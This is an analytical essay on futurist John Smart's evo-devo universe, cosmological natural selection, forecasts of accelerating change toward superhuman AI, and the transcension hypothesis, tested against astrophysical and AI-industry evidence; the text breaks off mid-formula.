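# John Smart's evo-devo account of accelerating change and the transcension hypothesis

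## Who is John Smart, and what is an evo-devo universe?

John M. Smart is an American futurist who argues that the universe develops somewhat like an embryo. He thinks that much of what happens in it is accidental, but that its starting conditions largely determine some developments, such as the appearance of galaxies, stars, planets, life, intelligence and then machine intelligence, in that order, wherever circumstances allow. He calls this an evo-devo universe, after evolutionary developmental biology ("evo-devo"), the field that studies how the growth of embryos and the evolution of species affect each other. He relies on the same idea when he predicts that change will keep accelerating until it produces AI beyond human ability, and that advanced civilizations will retreat into very small, dense structures instead of spreading among the stars. He also thinks that minds become more ethical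 as they become more intelligent.

Smart calls the idea "speculative philosophy and systems theory" in the abstract of his fullest early account. There he also drops the hyphen from "evo-devo" to distinguish his proposal from the biology he borrows from.

### From a website to an institute

Smart's program began as SingularityWatch.com, a website he started in 1999, according to Edge's short biographical page, *John Smart*. In 2003 he founded the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a nonprofit that held an annual conference at Stanford University until 2005. The conferences covered acceleration as a universal process, then virtual worlds, then artificial intelligence and the use of machines to extend human intelligence.

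The biological framing became central to the program in 2008, when Smart and the philosopher Clément Vidal started a research community called Evo Devo Universe. It held its first conference in Paris that October. Smart's chapter "Evo Devo Universe?" appeared in Dick and Lupisella's *Cosmos and Culture* (2009), a volume in NASA's history series. Springer published a collection of the community's research, *Evolution, Development and Complexity*, in 2019. Smart's foundation renamed the community the Evo-Devo Institute in 2024.

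Evo Devo Universe is a small community, sponsored by a nonprofit, that consists mainly of a moderated discussion list with roughly 120 scholars. To join, a person must have published at least one substantial article on a related topic, and web publications without peer review can count. The community's website also profiles many scientists whose work its organizers find useful, such as the biologist Michael Levin and the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. According to a disclaimer on the site, most of these scientists are not affiliated with the community and may not accept its assumptions.

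### Twins, and two universes

Smart uses "evolution" more narrowly than biologists do. He calls a process evolutionary if it is unpredictable and divergent and creates variety. A developmental process is predictable and convergent, and is part of a life cycle of birth, growth, reproduction, ageing and death. Most biologists treat natural selection as the core of evolution, but Smart thinks it results from the interaction between the two processes, in which evolution supplies the variants and development preserves whatever already works.

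Smart's standard example is identical twins. They start from the same genes, pass through the same stages in the womb, arrive at the same body plan, and mature and age at similar rates, but their fingerprints and the fine wiring of their brains differ. Smart calls the stages and the body plan developmental, and the fingerprints evolutionary. Even the shared traits depend on circumstances. His chapter for Dick and Lupisella includes a pair of twins whose overall growth diverged because one of them was malnourished at birth.

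The mission statement of Evo Devo Universe extends the example of the twins to two universes with identical physical constants, the numbers (such as particle masses and the strengths of forces) that physicists measure but cannot derive from theory. Each universe would have its own unrepeatable details, but the two would share a broad set of structures and a timetable for their appearance. The shared structures would include galaxies, stars and rocky planets and, according to the statement, may include life and intelligence. Almost everything distinctive in Smart's account depends on that last possibility, because we can expect stars in both universes without a theory of cosmic development.

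Smart counts a process as developmental if an observer with the right data or theory could predict it statistically. A failure to predict something therefore never shows that it was accidental, because a better theory might still turn up. In a disputed case, such as whether intelligence was bound to appear, applying the definition only restates the dispute.

Smart's rule of thumb is that about 95 percent of the creation and control in complex adaptive systems is local and unpredictable, and about 5 percent is developmental and predictable. He bases this on biological cases such as the slime mold *Dictyostelium*. He reports that perhaps 2 to 3 percent of its roughly 13,000 genes belong to the developmental toolkit, the genes that build the body and vary little between species. He adds that in a growing organ, a biologist could specify in advance where only a small fraction of cells will end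 up.

Applying that ratio, between 2 and 5 percent, to the cosmos needs a justification. Smart writes that the reasons for the rule are unclear to him, and he allows that it may partly reflect a bias in what scientists find easy to describe. The unit also varies, from genes in the slime mold to cells in the organ, and it is hard to say what one should count in a universe. If one counts constants, of which the community lists 31, then 5 percent is one or two. A shared ratio would matter if a shared mechanism produced it. In organisms the mechanism is selection, which conserves toolkit genes because changes to them usually wreck the embryo. The cosmic equivalent would require some universes to fail and others to leave descendants.

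### Universes that reproduce

This is why the analogy depends on reproduction. Many things change predictably without developing as an embryo does. Physical law is enough to explain why a star burns through its hydrogen on a schedule, but an embryo's schedule also depends on genes that survived selection over a long line of ancestors. Smart concedes that galaxies and the universe as a whole fit his scheme only if they replicate, with variation, in some wider environment of many universes.

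Smart takes the mechanism from the physicist Lee Smolin, who proposed in 1992 that universes reproduce through black holes. Smithsonian magazine's *Earth's Organisms Developed Via Evolution* traces the reasoning.

1. Matter that collapses into a black hole does not end at a point of infinite density. It rebounds and expands into a new region of space and time, a new universe.
2. The new universe inherits its parent's physics with small differences.
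3. The constants affect how many black holes a universe makes, and therefore how many offspring it has.
4. Over many generations, universes whose constants yield many black holes come to outnumber the rest.

A universe with constants $p$ produces $B(p)$ black holes. In each generation the universes near $p$ multiply by roughly $B(p)$, so after a long time nearly all universes have constants close to a peak of $B$. If ours is typical, slightly changing almost any constant should leave fewer black holes, meaning $B(p+\delta) < B(p)$ for most small changes $\delta$. Physicists can try to check this by working out how stars would behave under different constants.

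The first two steps remain guesses. The cosmologist Stephon Alexander told Smithsonian magazine that only a theory of quantum gravity could explain how a black hole passes on the laws of physics, and no one has finished such a theory. Academic cosmologists have mostly ignored the proposal.

Smart changes it in two ways. He gives intelligence a role in how universes reproduce, following a 1995 suggestion by the cosmologist Edward Harrison, and this is one reason black holes are the destination of advanced civilizations in his account. He also denies that our universe should produce as many black holes as possible. Organisms divide their energy between producing offspring and maintaining their own bodies, and he expects a similar trade-off in universes.

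### The neutron-star test

Smolin's version predicted that selection should have pushed the maximum mass of a neutron star as low as it could go, which astronomers could check. A neutron star is the crushed core left after some massive stars explode. A core above the maximum mass cannot support itself and becomes a black hole, so a lower maximum means more black holes.

The relevant constant is the mass of the strange quark, an elementary particle. In *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* (2004), Smolin built on a hypothesis by the physicists Hans Bethe and Gerald Brown. If the strange quark is lighter than some critical value, the cores of neutron stars contain a condensate of particles called kaons, and the maximum mass of these stars falls to about 1.5 times that of the Sun. If the quark is heavier, the maximum is almost certainly above 2 solar masses. The test is also attractive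 because, as *Is there a Darwinian Evolution of the Cosmos?* points out, the quark's mass could vary widely without much effect on chemistry, so a low value would be hard to explain away by the fact that observers can exist only where chemistry permits them.

Smolin put the limit at about 1.6 solar masses in *The status of cosmological natural selection* (2006), when all the well-measured neutron stars lay between 1.3 and 1.45. Brown, Lee and Rho wrote in *Kaon Condensation, Black Holes and Cosmological Natural Selection* (2008) that a star of about 2 solar masses would seriously damage or falsify both the kaon hypothesis and Smolin's theory. Astronomers have since found several such stars. The table combines masses from *Quantum-Gravity-Inspired Effects in Neutron Stars* (2026) with one from Linares's *Super-Massive Neutron Stars and Compact Binary Millisecond Pulsars* (2019).

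| Pulsar | Mass (Sun = 1) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| J1614−2230 | 1.97 | *Quantum-Gravity-Inspired Effects in Neutron Stars* |
| J0348+0432 | 2.01 | same |
| J0740+6620 | 2.08 | same |
| J2215+5135 | 2.27 ± 0.16 | Linares |
| J0952−0607 | about 2.35, more dependent on modeling | *Quantum-Gravity-Inspired Effects in Neutron Stars* |

In *The maximum mass of neutron stars may be higher than expected* (2021), Rocha, Bachega and colleagues inferred an even higher maximum of 2.5 to 2.6 solar masses from a statistical analysis of 96 binary systems. In 2004 Smolin had said that 2.5 solar masses would certainly be high enough to refute his hypothesis, but he meant the mass of a single observed star, not an inferred limit.

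He replied in 2012, after the first of these measurements, in *A perspective on the landscape problem*. He now placed the limit below 2 solar masses, which left the star of 1.97 just inside it. He added that a confirmed mass of around 2.4 would contradict the theory. The later measurements of 2.01 and 2.08 have reached and slightly passed his revised limit. His original limit of 1.6 has therefore failed, and the revised one is in serious doubt.

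Heavy neutron stars do not necessarily count against the wider theory, because the prediction combined a claim about selection with Bethe and Brown's claim about kaons, and the kaon claim could be wrong. Estimates of how much the strange quark's mass affects the number of black holes also differ greatly. *Is there a Darwinian Evolution of the Cosmos?* estimates that a heavy strange quark would reduce the number by a factor of ten or more. *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes* (2024) calls the prediction "blurry", on the grounds that the extra range of stellar masses would add few black holes. If the gain is that small, selection would have had little effect on the quark's mass.

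Smart's own version avoids this problem more easily because he never required black hole production to be at a maximum. But it is also harder to test, because a universe that only has to be good at making black holes, without his saying how good, is compatible with almost any neutron star.

Supporters of Smolin have recently found encouragement in a prediction by the novelist Julian Gough. He reasoned that the earliest ancestral universes must have made black holes in the simplest way, by the direct collapse of gas, and that our universe should repeat this early in its history. In July 2022, days before the James Webb Space Telescope released its first data, he predicted that giant black holes had formed first and that galaxies had grown quickly around them. The telescope did find galaxies forming earlier than astronomers had expected from standard models, and in one of them, 470 million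 years after the Big Bang, a black hole nearly as massive as all the surrounding stars. Gough's prediction was a good one, but some cosmologists had already proposed direct collapse without assuming that universes reproduce, and Alexander told Smithsonian magazine that the standard framework might also explain the findings.

### One universe, one Earth

A more basic difficulty, which pulsar observations can't resolve, is that cosmologists have only one universe to observe. People know which features of twins are developmental by comparing them. Someone who had seen only one human being could not tell that five fingers were to be expected and the pattern of the fingerprint was not. The cosmologist Jenny Wagner, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, compares the situation to "studying medicine on a single patient."

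Part of the problem goes away because the universe contains many galaxies and stars, which astronomers can compare with one another. But Earth is the only place where we know life, intelligence and technology have arisen, and these are the stages that matter most to Smart.

His main answer is convergent evolution, the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lineages. He relies on the paleontologist Simon Conway Morris, who has documented it in eyes, jointed limbs, tool use and many other traits. For example, water resists every swimmer in the same way, so fast swimmers on any Earth-like planet should end up streamlined, whatever accidents produced the first fin. Evo Devo Universe's *evo devo biology* therefore treats convergence as a sign of constraint on evolution. Conway Morris expects that if the "tape of life" ran again on a second Earth, many of the same general forms would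 return, perhaps including the 35 or so basic animal body plans, even though most species would be different.

Stephen Jay Gould, the paleontologist who made the replayed tape famous, drew the opposite conclusion from it. He thought that small accidents early in the history of life closed off whole branches later, so a second run would produce different life, very probably without anything like humans. He saw no built-in drive toward complexity or mind. The two men could agree that fins would recur and that particular species would not. They disagreed about how much of evolution is predictable, and above all about whether the emergence of intelligence is.

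On that point, the convergence record supports Smart less than it first appears to. Although eyes have evolved many times, a technological civilization has arisen only once. The lineages that converged also share ancestors, a genetic code and a planet, so they are less independent than life on two worlds would be. And any observer will find a history that led to observers, whether such histories are common or extremely rare. Smart responds in Dick and Lupisella that if the universe does develop, minds are a normal product of it and reasoning about randomly placed observers is the wrong method. This response assumes that the universe develops, which is the claim in dispute.

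His other answer is simulation. Researchers can change the constants in a model and see what changes, much as geneticists disable a gene and watch the embryo. Smart reports that by the mid-1990s Smolin had tested 8 of about 20 constants in simple models, and that our universe's values looked well suited both to long-lived, complex universes and to the production of black holes. Such work can show that a result is sensitive to a constant, but not which constants other universes have or whether other universes exist. Smart grants that nobody can yet assign probabilities to possible universes. He suggests testing evolution on Earth through long-running experiments on fast-breeding bacteria, such as Richard Lenski's with *E. coli*, in which biologists can repeat a short period of evolution. He asks readers to treat the hypothesis as a whole with caution, calling it "a self-selected and suspicious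 fantasy" until someone can evaluate it more objectively.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Smart uses the word "singularity" throughout his work, with different meanings in different places. A technological singularity is the arrival of machine intelligence that generally surpasses human intelligence. A developmental singularity, Smart's own term, is a later point at which a civilization has reorganized itself into matter of nearly black-hole density. He expects a long trend toward computing with less space, time, energy and matter to lead from the first to the second. In physics, a singularity is the center of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity give infinite densities and stop being usable. Smolin's rebound is a proposal about what happens there instead. A technological singularity would not require exotic gravity, so a person can expect one without accepting Smart's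 views on black holes.

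## Why does Smart expect accelerating change to produce AI beyond human ability?

Smart thinks the most complex systems in the universe keep getting smaller, faster and more efficient, and that computers come next after brains. He gave an early version of the argument in May 2003 to about 30 people in a Stanford dormitory lounge, as Chou recorded in *Understanding the Singularity* (2003). This section draws on that talk and on what Smart's organizations have published since.

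1. The most complex systems appear in ever smaller regions: first galaxies, then stars and planets, then living things, brains and computer chips.
2. Each technology follows an S-curve. It improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off as it nears its limits.
3. A denser and more efficient technology replaces it and starts a new S-curve from a higher level.
4. The replacements come faster and faster, partly because better computers help engineers design the next ones.
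5. Nothing halts this succession at the level of the human brain, so machines eventually pass it.

The third step matters most. Bacteria in a dish multiply until they run out of food or competitors crowd them out, and Smart accepts that most growth ends this way. He makes an exception for computing because each new generation of hardware needs fewer resources for the same calculation and has no rival of similar complexity. According to Chou's notes, Smart said, "Computation is the only thing in the universe that doesn't slow down."

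The fifth step has a gap, because a machine can have plenty of computing power but lack the software to make it intelligent. In 2003 Smart expected machines to find that software largely by themselves, citing programs that already laid out computer chips and evolutionary computation, in which a program tries millions of designs and keeps the best. By 2025 his view had changed. He writes that advanced and trustworthy AI will have to retrace the intelligence, emotions and social instincts that evolution gave us, and that there is much more to be discovered in neuroscience and genetics first (Smart, 2025). The date would then depend on biological research instead of mostly on hardware, as it did in his 2003 account.

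### Four resources

STEM compression is Smart's name for the claimed rise in computation per unit of space, time, energy and matter in the most complex systems. (In 2003 he called it MEST compression.)

His example for space is the series in step 1, which the Acceleration Studies Foundation begins with the large-scale structure of the early universe and ends with digital learning systems on Earth. Some of this shrinkage is trivial, because a star has to be smaller than its galaxy. The move from brains to chips is more informative, since chips did not have to form inside brains.

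Evo Devo Universe puts the "native learning rate" of deep learning at least a million times faster than the electrical pulses in brains. That ratio is about right for signals, since neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and transistors switch billions of times. But AI doesn't necessarily learn a million times faster, because a language model is trained on far more text than any child hears before it can hold a conversation.

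On energy, Smart cites the chip pioneer Carver Mead, who observed that computing becomes more physically efficient over time. On matter, he cites Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power for the same money. He extends the trend back 110 years, across five kinds of hardware listed by the futurist Ray Kurzweil: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. A chip weighing a few grams now does more computing than a room full of vacuum tubes once did.

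The foundation groups these trends under "densification" and adds "dematerialization", the replacement of physical activity by information and simulation, as when engineers crash a simulated car instead of a real one. It says science has yet to validate these processes as drivers of acceleration, and it has proposed a sensible test, for which it is seeking funds. Researchers would compare how fast computing, storage, bandwidth and energy production have improved, and check whether the fastest gains came where miniaturization and virtualization were fastest. For the test to be fair, they would have to score each technology for miniaturization before looking at its gains.

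### Energy per gram

Much of the numerical support comes from the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who measures complexity by energy rate density, the energy that flows through each gram of a system each second. For a system with power $P$ and mass $m$,

$$\Phi = \frac{P}{m}.$$

Chaisson uses ergs, and one watt is 10 million ergs per second. The table gives the values Smart showed in 2003, from Chou's notes.

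| System | Φ (erg per second per gram) |
|---|---|
| Galaxies | 0.5 |
| Stars | 2 |
| Early planets | 75 |
| Plants | 900 |
| Animals | 20,000 |
| Human brains | 150,000 |
| Human culture | 500,000 |
| Internal combustion engines | about 1 million |
| Jet engines | about 100 million |
| Pentium chips | about 100 billion |

A brain runs on about 20 watts, or $2 \times 10^8$ ergs per second, and weighs about 1,400 grams, so it uses roughly 143,000 ergs per second per gram.

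An AI chip's value depends on which parts are weighed. Nvidia's B200, a chip widely used for AI, draws about 1,000 watts, and its processor silicon weighs roughly 3 grams. That gives about 3 billion ergs per second per gram, more than 20,000 times the brain's value. But the silicon can't run without memory, power supplies and cooling. A complete server with eight of these chips draws about 14 kilowatts and weighs about 140 kilograms, so its value is about 1 million, seven times the brain's and the same as a car engine's. The Pentium figure implies 10,000 watts per gram. Since a Pentium drew a few tens of watts, that figure must be based on only a few milligrams of the chip.

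Jet engines are a more familiar problem for the measure, because they score nearly 700 times higher than brains and nobody thinks they are more intelligent. Evo Devo Universe concedes that jet engines and explosions have high values without being obviously complex in the adaptive sense, but still defends the measure as a useful correlate of the major transitions in cosmic and biological history.

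For Smart's purposes there is a worse difficulty, which is that energy per gram and STEM compression can move in opposite directions. Write $\eta$ for the number of computations a system gets from each unit of energy. Then

$$\text{computation per second per gram} = \eta \times \Phi.$$

A jet engine has a large $\Phi$ and an $\eta$ of zero. If engineers redesign a chip to do the same work on half the power, $\eta$ doubles and $\Phi$ halves, so the chip is better by Smart's standard but ranks lower on Chaisson's scale. A rising $\Phi$ therefore supports the compression claim only with separate evidence about $\eta$, and there is no agreed way to count computations in galaxies and plants.

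### Is change really accelerating?

Smart's 2003 schedule shows how much an acceleration curve can owe to the person who draws it. He divided history since 1390 into technological cycles, including three scientific revolutions and three industrial ones. The first cycle lasts 110 years and each later one is ten years shorter. Because

$$110 + 100 + 90 + \dots + 10 = 660,$$

the series has to run out in 2050. Smart then allows a last decade of even shorter cycles, which brings him to a technological singularity around 2060. The date follows from the ten-year steps, and the steps follow from where he placed the boundaries. A historian who counted two industrial revolutions instead of three would get a different pattern. Smart himself described the schedule as a "caricature".

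Longer lists of milestones, from the first cells to the internet, have the same weakness. We know more about recent centuries, so we pick more events from them, and the gaps between milestones shrink toward the present. Evo Devo Universe accepts that the choice of milestones "can be arbitrary" and warns its own members about motivated reasoning, but answers that dozens of scholars with many different models have found acceleration in life, culture and technology on Earth. Their agreement is some reassurance, but less than dozens of independent measurements would be, because the scholars draw on much of the same history.

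The physicist Theodore Modis accepts the milestones and disputes the curve. If complexity $C$ follows an S-curve with a ceiling $K$,

$$C(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t-t_0)}},$$

then well before the midpoint $t_0$ it is almost exactly $K e^{r(t-t_0)}$, an exponential. Someone who has data only from the early part can't tell the two apart or work out where the ceiling is. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis fitted both kinds of curve to thirteen sets of milestones and preferred the S-curve. On that fit, change had already reached its maximum rate and would slow from then on.

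Smart replies with the third step of his argument, that when one technology saturates, another takes over. The Singularity Weblog titled its 2012 interview with him "Accelerating Change Isn't Slowing Down". Modis can answer that a chain of S-curves may itself level off, and past replacements don't guarantee the next one. Gordon Moore, whose law Smart relies on, also doubts a technological singularity, according to *Technological singularity* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

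Recent AI results are evidence against a general slowdown since 2002, at least in some fields. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong author djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. This burst fits Smart's expectations better than Modis's, though it does not show what will follow.

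Robert Aunger's objection is that major transitions came at longer and longer intervals from the Big Bang until life began, a 2007 finding reported by Evo Devo Universe. Quarks combined within microseconds and atomic nuclei formed within minutes. The universe became transparent after about 300,000 years, the first stars formed after about 100 million years, and the first galaxies after about a billion. Over much of the same period, Chaisson's energy rate density was rising in some local systems, so the two standard ways of measuring the growth of complexity disagree for billions of years.

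Life did not accelerate change immediately, either. The community estimates that it took 1.5 billion years to get from the earliest microbes to cyanobacteria, another billion to reach cells with nuclei, and 1 to 1.5 billion more before large animals appeared about 575 million years ago. It calls acceleration "debatable" in this early period and robust only afterwards, so the robust pattern covers about 4 percent of the universe's history, on one planet.

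Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" squeezes the history of the universe into a year, with events crowding into the last days. In 2001 Smart proposed a U-shaped version with events crowded at both ends, which allows for an early slowdown. Evo Devo Universe adds that early embryos slow down too, and suggests why a universe might speed up later. In organisms, runaway feedback often drives irreversible steps such as birth, in which each contraction triggers stronger ones. Acceleration might play a similar part in the reproduction of universes. The community calls this idea speculative. It rests on the unproven claim that universes reproduce, and it gives no rate of acceleration that anyone could check.

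### Smart's forecasts and AI in late 2026

Smart has dated few of his AI forecasts, and most of the dated ones are about talking assistants. In a 2006 interview, Elon University's *One of 24 Metaverse Summit question-answer sets*, he expected people to converse with computers between 2012 and 2019. He thought that after 2016 a "digital twin" would whisper forgotten words in his ear and handle simple scheduling. In an essay that the blog Afflictor quotes in *Twins Will Start Out Primitive*, he expected good conversational interfaces in about 2015 to 2020. A September 2014 interview that Smart lists among his writings on the topic carried the headline prediction that such twins could start making decisions for us within five years.

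The modest version of Smart's 2006 forecast holds up fairly well. He expected people to talk to machines in a sort of pidgin and not think of them as intelligent, which fairly describes Siri (2011) and Alexa (2014). He also expected children in 2015 to learn anything they wanted by talking to a phone, but that became possible only with ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and its successors. Assistants that make decisions for their users also came later than the 2014 headline suggested.

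His long-range forecasts, by contrast, have been too late. His 2003 schedule placed the emergence of "significant though still limited autonomy" in AI between 2040 and 2050, and machines' claims of self-awareness around 2060. But OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reported that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 percent in March. Limited autonomy has arrived well over a decade earlier than Smart forecast, though it is too soon to judge his 2060 date.

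In January 2025 Smart became more cautious, predicting that AI would improve only incrementally over the next ten years and that "truly self-improving AI" would come later. Less than two years on, the first prediction looks wrong, given AI's results in mathematics and the growth in what agents can do unaided. The second is unsettled. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). This matters for the fourth step of Smart's argument because machines can do much of the work of building their successors without producing them any sooner, if progress still has to wait for people to do the rest.

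He also expected personal AIs to stay weak and little used for at least a decade. A personal AI, in his sense, is an assistant that keeps its user's data private and acts for the user instead of for a company or advertisers. OpenAI (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, so people have adopted AI assistants. But most of them use a service that a large company controls, and Smart did predict that AI would remain "mostly top down" in these years.

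According to the directory Reletter, Smart expects leading AI designers to increasingly copy biology's evolutionary and developmental methods, a prediction he makes in *A biomicry approach to designing safer, more ethical, and loyal AI systems*, from his newsletter *Natural Alignment*. This prediction is harder to score because the summary gives no date and no measure of copying. Neural networks borrow loosely from brains, but engineers train them mainly with backpropagation, which has no agreed counterpart in biology.

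By 2026 Smart was describing the transition as under way. His essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays* opens with OpenAI's announcement of 5 February 2026 about debugging by its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and he writes that people and AIs are now creating a new symbiotic stage of life on Earth. He had made a similar case in an interview with Daniel Faggella, which a podcast directory dates to 30 January 2026. According to Faggella's summary for *The Trajectory*, Smart sees intelligence as passing through constrained stages, from chemistry to biology to nervous systems to digital cognition. He presents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, as a "meta-system transition" on the scale of the first cells or the first brains. The cyberneticist Valentin Turchin coined the term for the appearance of a new level of control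 over existing systems.

Smart says such transitions bring large jumps in speed, agency and the ability to model the world. AI already works much faster than people at many tasks, and AI agents now act for hours without instructions. Cells and brains also maintain themselves, and living things reproduce both, but AI still depends on people for chips, electricity and repairs. The comparison with cells is therefore a forecast of what AI will become, and it gives no date.

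### More efficient and hungrier

Current AI is a better test of compression than galaxies are, because researchers can measure it. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 36 units of computation today would take one unit in two years. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, which is fewer than outsiders had generally estimated.

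These findings support Smart, though not quite in the way his definition suggests. What an AI system achieves per unit of energy is a product of two things:

$$\frac{\text{ability}}{\text{energy}} = \frac{\text{ability}}{\text{computation}} \times \frac{\text{computation}}{\text{energy}}.$$

STEM compression concerns the second factor, which improves as hardware gets better. Ho and colleagues measured the first, which improves when people find better methods, even if the chips stay the same. Smart could reasonably count this improvement as dematerialization, since knowledge takes the place of hardware, but it is weak evidence that intelligence must move into denser matter.

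Meanwhile, the industry's total resource use is growing substantially. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed over $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026. The total covers data centers, equipment, energy, long leases and some unrelated items. In *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency (2025) estimated that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and projected that they would use about 945 by 2030.

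Efficiency and consumption can rise together because people use more of a thing when it gets cheaper. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed this in 1865 with coal, when better steam engines led Britain to burn more of it. Suppose each computation takes energy $e$, and the number of computations people want grows as $e^{-\varepsilon}$ when $e$ falls. Total energy use is then proportional to

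$$e \times e^{-\varepsilon} = e^{1-\varepsilon}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is above 1, every gain in efficiency raises total energy use. With $\varepsilon = 1.5$, for example, cutting the energy per computation to a quarter leads people to run eight times as many computations, which doubles total energy use. AI companies also have a reason to use their savings to run larger experiments. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

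STEM compression is a claim about resources per computation, so the build-out doesn't refute it. But the build-out is evidence against the idea that a more advanced civilization will need less energy and matter overall. It also weakens Smart's argument that, because each calculation needs fewer resources over time, computing escapes the limits that stop bacteria from growing. If the number of calculations grows faster than the resources per calculation fall, the industry will still run short of electricity and money. The Next Web reports that the boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they are spending more cash than their businesses bring in.

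## Why would advanced civilizations move into inner space, and can that be tested?

Smart's transcension hypothesis is that advanced civilizations move into "inner space", the domain of very small, dense and fast structures, and end up in something like a black hole. He made the case in *The transcension hypothesis*, published in *Acta Astronautica* in September 2012. He revised the paper in 2018, and the two versions differ in places, including on messages between civilizations. The detailed sequence and numerical estimates given here come from the 2018 text, so he may have added some of them after the journal article.

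The opposing view, the expansion hypothesis, is that at least some advanced civilizations spread through space. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilizations, is a problem for this view. In *Fermi's Paradox*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2009) reports estimates that a civilization could colonize the galaxy in 1 million to 100 million years. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the median Earth-like planet in the Milky Way is nearly 2 billion years older. If civilizations are common and even a few of them expand, at least one should have reached us long ago. Smart's explanation is that all advanced civilizations moved into inner space instead.

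Smart also prefers the cosmologist John Barrow's measure of progress to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's. In 1964 Kardashev ranked civilizations by whether they use the energy of a planet (Type I), a star (Type II) or a galaxy (Type III). Barrow ranked them by the smallest things they can manipulate, from objects of their own size down through genes, molecules, atoms and particles to the structure of space and time. Humanity has done better on Barrow's scale, since we can edit genes and move single atoms but use only a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Still, a civilization can advance on both scales at once, as the AI build-out shows.

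### From planets to black holes

Smart proposes that a civilization first turns its planets into computing matter, packed as densely as physics allows. It then compresses this matter into a black hole with the mass of a planet. The black hole feeds slowly on the local star and eventually merges with those of other civilizations.

The feeding makes some sense as a way to get energy. Ćirković notes that fusion in stars converts less than 1 percent of their mass into usable energy, and that the gravity of a dense stellar remnant could supply at least ten times more. The collapse is much harder to achieve. Jupiter is about 140,000 kilometers across, and a black hole of the same mass would be less than 6 meters across. Jupiter's own gravity is far too weak to crush it to that size, and nobody knows how to build a machine that could. The merger is doubtful too, because over very long periods close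 encounters between stars throw most of them out of a galaxy before they can meet at its center.

Smart expects civilizations to reach the limits of computing 250 to 600 years from now, though neither number is specifically about black holes. The lower number comes from the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that computers were about 40 powers of ten short of the physical maximum. Moore's law would close that gap in 250 years if it continued, which Lloyd called "highly unlikely".

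The upper number comes from *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), in which Krauss and Starkman imagined a civilization that sends out self-replicating machines at nearly the speed of light, turns all the matter they reach into energy and beams it home. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the machines can reach only a finite amount of matter, enough to process about $10^{120}$ bits. That is about 400 doublings, or 600 years at 18 months each. So Smart's upper limit assumes the most ambitious expansion possible, and a civilization that stayed at home would run out of resources sooner.

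### What compression buys

Lloyd's maximum depends on energy. A system with energy $E$ can perform at most

$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

operations per second, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. Size does not appear in the formula. If a computer could use all the energy in its mass ($E = mc^2$), one kilogram would perform about $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second whether it filled a liter or was a black hole. The table gives Lloyd's results for one kilogram, and the results of applying the same formulas to the mass of Jupiter.

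| | Operations per second | Memory (bits) | Time for a signal to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg in a liter | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 2 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ s |
| 1 kg black hole | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ s |
| Jupiter's mass at Jupiter's size | 10⁷⁸ | 4 × 10⁵⁸ | 0.5 s |
| Jupiter-mass black hole | 10⁷⁸ | 10⁷¹ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ s |

Compressing a one-kilogram computer into a black hole has mostly disadvantages. Signals cross the computer much faster, which helps with calculations whose steps must follow one another, but compression adds no operations and removes nearly all the memory. The black hole would also evaporate in about $10^{-19}$ seconds.

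Smart's argument for black holes is stronger at the scale he has in mind. A black hole's memory grows with the square of its mass, while the memory of matter at ordinary density grows only in proportion to mass. Above about $6 \times 10^{14}$ kilograms, roughly the mass of an asteroid 8 kilometers across, a black hole holds more. A Jupiter-mass hole would hold about a trillion times more than the same mass at Jupiter's size, although it would perform no more operations per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that the maximum speed is lower, about $10^{47}$ operations per second for a one-kilogram hole, because gravity limits how accurate any clock can be.

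Lloyd proposes reading a black hole computer's result from the faint radiation the hole gives off as it evaporates, but he says that only a theory of quantum gravity can settle whether this would work. A black hole with Jupiter's mass is colder than the radiation left over from the Big Bang, so at present it would absorb more radiation than it emitted. Its users would have to wait far longer than the current age of the universe for their result. Smart can reply that they live inside the black hole and don't need to send anything out, but then they would have to survive there.

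Starting from much the same wish to save resources as Smart, Ćirković and Robert Bradbury proposed in 2006 that advanced civilizations would instead migrate to the cold outer rim of the galaxy. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so computing takes less energy in cold places.

### Slow clocks

Smart's abstract also lists "forward time travel" among the attractions of black holes. Clocks run slowly near a black hole, so a civilization there could watch the rest of cosmic history go by quickly and would not have to wait long, by its own clocks, to merge with others.

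The effect is real, but using it is extremely demanding. A clock that hovers at radius $r$ outside a nonrotating hole of radius $r_g$ runs at

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{r_g}{r}}$$

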